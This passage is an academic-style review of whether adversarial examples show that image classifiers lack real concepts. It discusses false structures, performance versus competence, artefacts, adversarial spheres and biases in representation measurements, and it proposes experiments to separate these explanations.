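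Thesing and colleagues call such a substitute a false structure. Let f be the function that gives the correct label, and let T be the set of training inputs. A function g with the same labels is a false structure relative to T if

g(x) = f(x) for every x in T, but g(x) ≠ f(x) for some x outside T

and if the condition that defines each class in g differs from the corresponding condition in f. Their conjecture is that current training forces classifiers to learn a false structure, with three properties:

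- It correlates well with the real structure, which explains the classifier's success.
- It is unstable, which explains the adversarial examples.
- It is simpler than the real structure, so training finds it more easily and from fewer examples.

They do not expect a mathematical proof, because real networks are produced by inexact computations that rarely reach a true minimum of the training error. They compare the conjecture to a postulate in physics, which theory and experiments can support but not prove. As existing evidence, they cite evolved images that networks label confidently, attacks that alter a single pixel, and nearly invisible patterns that change more than 90% of a network's labels when added to every image.

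They also ran two experiments. In one, each input had two numbers. The first lay between about 0.74 and 1, a range divided into seven intervals whose correct labels alternated between 1 and 0. The second could give a clue to the label by being 0.0001 if the label was 1 and zero otherwise. The researchers kept the first number at least 0.01 from the edge of its interval, so a change 100 times as large as the clue would not alter the correct label.

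| Training examples | Clue present | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Yes | The clue |
| 5,000 | No | Neither |
| 5,000 | Yes | The clue |
| 10,000 | No | The intervals |

A network of this size can provably represent the intervals, so the networks that learned the clue were not too small for the real rule. Networks could learn the clue from seven examples but needed more than 5,000 to learn the intervals.

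In the other experiment, a small convolutional network had to tell horizontal stripes from vertical ones. The 60 training images covered every position of a stripe three pixels wide in a 32 × 32 image. The researchers also made every pixel brighter by a = 0.01 if the stripe was vertical and darker by the same amount if it was horizontal. This shift is under three grey levels out of 255, too small to notice. They then tested the network on images with smaller brightness shifts, either in the same direction as in training for each orientation or reversed.

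| Brightness shift a | Accuracy, same coding | Accuracy, reversed coding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.009 to 0.010 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.008 to 0.009 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.007 to 0.008 | 98.7% | 0% |
| 0.006 to 0.007 | 98.5% | 0.6% |

The obvious candidate for the false structure is total brightness. A stripe has 96 light pixels, so the pixel values sum to 96 + 1,024a for a vertical stripe and 96 − 1,024a for a horizontal one. A network that classified stripes by this sum alone would have scored 100% and 0% in every row. Thesing and colleagues conclude that the actual network learned something close to this rule, and that it is difficult to identify a false structure precisely even in a case this simple.

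### How far the conjecture reaches

Both experiments show that a network can rely on a faint, fragile clue instead of a sturdy pattern that people would use, but they do not show how often this happens. In the stripe experiment, the researchers ran the training a few times to get a network that scored exactly 0% on reversed images, since some runs produced a slightly different rule. Each run made only ten passes through the 60 images, all processed together, so the network's weights changed only ten times. In the interval experiment, the researchers say that no amount of data would teach a network the intervals while the clue was present, but they tested the clue with at most 5,000 examples, which were too few for a network to learn the intervals even without it.

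The researchers put a perfect clue into each training set, but natural photographs may not contain one. Ilyas and colleagues partly addressed this with relabelling experiments, in which they found faint patterns in real photographs that predict the label and are easy to reverse. Other results count against the word "forces" in the conjecture. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that carried no useful pattern, so instability does not always come from a predictive substitute. Adversarial training also gives the same architectures much more stable boundaries.

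Thesing and colleagues also rely on a theorem by Bastounis, Hansen and Vlacic. For certain classification tasks, it proves that a network can minimise the training error and get an arbitrarily large test set right, yet be wrong at points as close as one likes to a training example. The theorem shows that such a network exists, but it does not show that training will find it. It also requires a very large training set, with at least

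3 × (N₁ + 1) × (N₂ + 1) × …

examples, where N₁, N₂ and so on are the widths of the hidden layers. For three hidden layers of 100 units, that is about 3.1 million examples, compared with 50,000 in CIFAR-10. Modern image classifiers usually have far more capacity relative to their data.

The definition of a false structure is a bigger problem for the argument about concepts. It concerns only the labels a function gives, so any two-class network that labels all its training images correctly but mislabels one other image has learned a false structure. That network might have excellent features and a decision boundary that is wrong in only one place. In the stripe experiment, some hidden units could have responded to the stripe's direction while the output layer relied on brightness, but the researchers did not check. Even if the conjecture is true of every classifier, it shows only that the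 labels follow the wrong rule, not what the hidden layers represent.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists face a similar problem when they study infants and animals, whose behaviour may not reveal everything they know. They therefore distinguish competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does in a particular test. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction to neural networks. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, which suggests that they expect it to fall and drop their toys because their hands are clumsy. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, perhaps because of their vocal tracts, so researchers tried to teach one sign language. He learned some words but never the grammar, which is better evidence of missing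 competence than a failure to speak.

Firestone draws three conditions for a fair comparison from studies of people and machines:

- **Give the machine human limits.** In one study, an attack had to fool networks that received images through a model of the retina. To turn "cat" into "dog", it had to add features that looked like a dog's to people too, and people who saw the images briefly also tended to answer "dog".
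- **Give people the machine's limits.** People who have to choose among a network's labels for a strange pattern agree with the network more often than chance.
- **Fit the task to each system.** People can recognise an object in a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks past a certain point, when their accuracy suddenly collapses. Networks showed only a gradual decline on the same patches, but researchers had selected those patches using people. When other researchers selected patches using the networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed suddenly too.

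Because of these conditions, the label a classifier is forced to assign to static is weak evidence about its concepts. Some evidence for the argument remains, since ordinary classifiers still labeled meaningless images as digits when they could answer "none".

Firestone also describes a difference that remains when all three conditions are met. Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks on simple drawings of two shapes. The networks easily learned to tell whether the shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but stayed at or near chance when they had to say whether the two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. People and networks had the same two possible answers, each drawing had a correct one, and poor human eyesight could not explain the gap because people did better. This is much better evidence that a network lacks an ability than an odd label on a double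 exposure, although it concerns only these nine networks and how they were trained.

Researchers can excuse any failure by crediting a network with hidden competence, unless they have a way to test for it. For example, many networks label a cat with an elephant's skin "elephant", but after training on images with misleading textures, they label it "cat". Firestone concludes that the networks could already classify by shape and had not needed to. But the new training changed the weights, so the result shows that the architecture can learn to use shape, not that the original networks already represented it. A better test keeps the hidden layers fixed and changes only the readout, as Wei and colleagues did when they trained a linear layer on CLIP's features to predict human disagreement.

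### Artefacts that carry information

An odd output can be useful without being correct. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner says that the debate has treated a network's strange features as either noise or signal, and adds artefacts as another possibility. An artefact comes from an interaction between the input and the way a system processes it. For example, a lens flare reliably indicates where a bright light is, but no object in the scene has the flare's shape.

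A mathematical example is the Gibbs phenomenon. A sum of many smooth waves can approximate a function that jumps from −1 to 1, but the sum overshoots next to the jump, peaking at about 1.18. Adding more waves moves the peak closer to the jump without making it much smaller. The peak therefore accurately indicates where the jump is, even though its height is misleading about the function's value. Buckner suggests that some of the features behind adversarial examples could be like this, but it is unknown whether they are.

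Whether a pattern is an artefact also depends on the purpose. A film director may add lens flares deliberately, and a pattern that people cannot see may be real, as some colours in birds' feathers are. Buckner connects this to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before a certain date or blue after it. Every emerald examined before that date was both green and grue, so the observations alone could not justify predicting that later ones would be green. The classifier's training data have the same limitation because they fit both "fire truck" and "blue line".

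For everyday categories, people determine which rule is right, because "cat" means what people use it to mean. So it is reasonable to call a brightness rule for cats false, however well it predicts. In protein folding, which Buckner also discusses, human intuition doesn't determine which rule is right, and a pattern that looks alien to people could be a discovery.

Buckner adds that adversarial images usually have no ground truth, because someone made them only so that people and networks would disagree. This is convincing for evolved patterns and mixtures, but less so for a panda photograph with invisible changes, since the image still records a real panda.

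Buckner suggests three ways to tell artefacts from real features. Researchers could trace each kind of feature to the design choices that produce it, check whether very different methods find the same feature, and test whether acting on the feature changes anything in the world. Adversarial examples do reasonably well on the second test, because many fool networks with different architectures. But those networks usually share training data and learn by gradient descent, so their agreement is not fully independent. Metamers do worse on this test because other networks often cannot recognise them, so they look more like artefacts of one network.

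### Learning something other than the intended rule

Adversarial examples support the conclusion that a network has learned something other than what its designer intended, which is a more modest claim than that it lacks understanding. For example, a network meant to pick out pictures of birds labels some images "bird" that contain no bird and misses some that clearly show one. People disagree about how serious this problem is and whether better training can fix it.

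Optimists point to adversarial training. After enough of this training, an attack on an MNIST digit classifier has to make changes that a person would recognise, such as removing part of the loop of a 9 to turn it into a 7 or a 4. Changes designed on adversarially trained networks can also influence how people classify images. On this view, the original network relied on useful but fragile patterns, and better training can fix that.

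Sceptics reply that adversarial training treats a symptom. Someone must specify which changes an attacker may make, and the changed images need correct labels. The usual method copies the label of the original image, which works only for small changes. Larger changes would require new labels, and a mixture of a cat and a lorry may have no correct label. Sceptics also object that a network may give a confident answer when an object's texture fits one class and its shape another.

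Making models larger may reduce that last problem. ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, followed shape rather than texture in 87% of such conflicts, while people did so in 96%. But such large models also differ from earlier ones in their training data and methods, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from size. Another reply is that people faced with something unfamiliar can experiment, think and ask each other as well as look, while a classifier passes the image through its layers once.

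Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, studied a case where the intended rule is simple and known. Points lay on one of two spheres with the same centre, with radii of 1 and 1.3, in a space of many dimensions. The network's boundary had the form

α₁x₁² + α₂x₂² + … + αₙxₙ² = 1

and it had to learn the αs. To classify every point correctly, each α must lie between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. After a million training examples, the network made no errors on 10 million random test points, yet most of its αs were outside this range, so there were points on both spheres that it got wrong.

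This is possible because the squared coordinates of a random point on the inner sphere add up to 1 and are spread over all the dimensions, so the left side is close to the average of the αs. If half of the αs are 0.3 and half are 1.3, the average is 0.8, well below 1. For the outer sphere, the sum is about 0.8 × 1.69 = 1.35, well above 1. In 500 dimensions, almost no random point would be misclassified. But if a point on the inner sphere lies along an axis whose α is 1.3, the sum is 1.3, so the network assigns it to the outer sphere.

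The example is unusually good support for premise 2. A network with a single α for all dimensions would have a unified mechanism, and any value of α that worked for random points would work for every point. Separate αs are a fractured version of the same rule, because each can be wrong as long as the others compensate. So organisation can prevent errors on unusual inputs if the unified rule is the true one. Whether it does so in image classifiers depends on whether their errors arise in a similar way.

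### When measurements misstate the computation

To tell whether erratic outputs show a lack of understanding, researchers have to measure how a classifier represents its categories, and common measurements can be misleading. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on inputs of 32 ones and zeros. Each network was trained to output an easy feature, the value of one particular digit, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other digits was odd. By the end of training, the networks got both right every time on new inputs.

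Even so, the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer. On a plot of the two directions with the most variation, the activity formed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature. When the researchers kept only those two directions, the network still classified the easy feature perfectly but was at chance on the hard one. It stayed at chance on the hard feature until they kept at least four directions. Someone who saw only the plot might conclude that the network had not learned the hard feature.

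Lampinen and colleagues also checked that the network used what they had measured. Shifting the activity along the hard feature's direction flipped the network's answers about that feature and left its answers about the easy one unchanged, unless the shift was extremely large. Likewise, shifting the activity along the easy feature's direction flipped the answers about the easy feature but not the hard one. The hard feature needed a much smaller shift, which they note might affect how well each feature withstands disturbances.

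Suppose a layer has two units. The first is 10 or −10 depending on the easy feature, and the second is 1 or −1 depending on the hard one. The easy feature accounts for 100/101 of the variation, or about 99%. Both features are equally easy to read, and neither interferes with the other. But a shift of just over 1 can reverse the hard feature, while reversing the easy one takes a shift of more than 10. An output that depends on the hard feature could therefore be unstable even though the layer represents both features clearly and separately.

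The bias also affects comparisons between networks. A common method counts two networks as similar if they represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. By this measure, a network that computes hard features could look more like one that computes only easy features than like another that computes hard ones. The same problem could affect comparisons between networks and brains.

The bias is difficult to correct for because its direction varies. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap, and features rarer in the data accounted for less of the variation. In pictures of single objects, plain convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, whereas ResNets favoured shape, although both learned colour first. With three objects and simpler questions about them, ResNets favoured colour and texture too.

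These results weaken some of the evidence for internal disorder. Kumar and colleagues mapped the directions of greatest variation in their trained skull network and found little order, but a tidy mechanism could lie in directions with less variation. Yao's maps of cats and dogs also relied on the two directions of greatest variation. The distortions that Kumar and colleagues produced by changing weights are better evidence, because they show what happens when part of the mechanism changes. Lampinen and colleagues studied small networks trained to report each feature separately, so the size of the bias in an ordinary image classifier is unknown.

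### Tests that could separate the explanations

Researchers could test each possible cause of erratic outputs by changing it while holding the others fixed. To test the role of features, they could train one classifier on ordinary photographs and another on photographs with misleading textures, so that the second relies more on shape. They would then adjust the training until both classifiers' decision boundaries were equally far from the test images. If the shape-based classifier gave more orderly labels between examples, the features would be a likely cause. If both gave equally fragmented labels, the position of the boundary would be a better explanation.

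Matching the boundary would be difficult. The distance to its nearest point doesn't determine most of its shape, so researchers should also match how much random noise it takes to change each image's label. Bell and colleagues measured this and the angle at which lines between natural and adversarial images cross the boundary. They also made networks more robust by adding a training term that compares the network's gradients with the data manifold, which is another way to adjust the distance. Both this method and adversarial training could also change the features, so researchers would have to measure them again after matching.

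The opposite test would freeze the hidden layers and change only the normalisation before the output. Suppose the last hidden layer has activity h and the logit for class k is wₖ · h, with no added constant. Dividing h by its length gives

new zₖ = (wₖ · h) / ‖h‖

Dividing an input's logits by the length of h scales them all by the same factor, so the label stays the same, but the confidence can change greatly. If two logits are 20 and 10 and h has a length of 10, they become 2 and 1, and the confidence falls from 99.995% to 73%. The features are identical before and after, so any overconfidence that this removes is not evidence about them. Fragmented labels would remain and would need another explanation. Layer normalisation can also change outputs far from the data without improving the categories, but this version changes only the confidence.

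The most direct test of premise 2 would be to repair the representation, perhaps with the second network that Sheppard and colleagues used, and then retest the classifier between examples. Researchers should keep mixtures out of the training so that the classifier cannot learn the desired outputs directly. They would also need a control classifier, in which they smooth the outputs to the same extent but do not repair the features. They should measure organisation by changing the hidden activity, because measures based on variation can miss a feature that the network uses.

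The retest should include inputs that lie between the training examples and have correct answers. Computer-generated scenes would work, because a designer can leave certain combinations of shape, colour and position out of the training data and still know the right label for each. If the repaired classifier made fewer errors on these scenes than the smoothed one, and also labelled pixel mixtures in a more orderly way, that would support premise 2. If its errors remained and differed from one training run to the next, missing training data would be the more likely cause. If a classifier with well-organised features labelled the new scenes correctly but still gave erratic labels on mixtures, its behaviour on mixtures would be a poor guide to its concepts.
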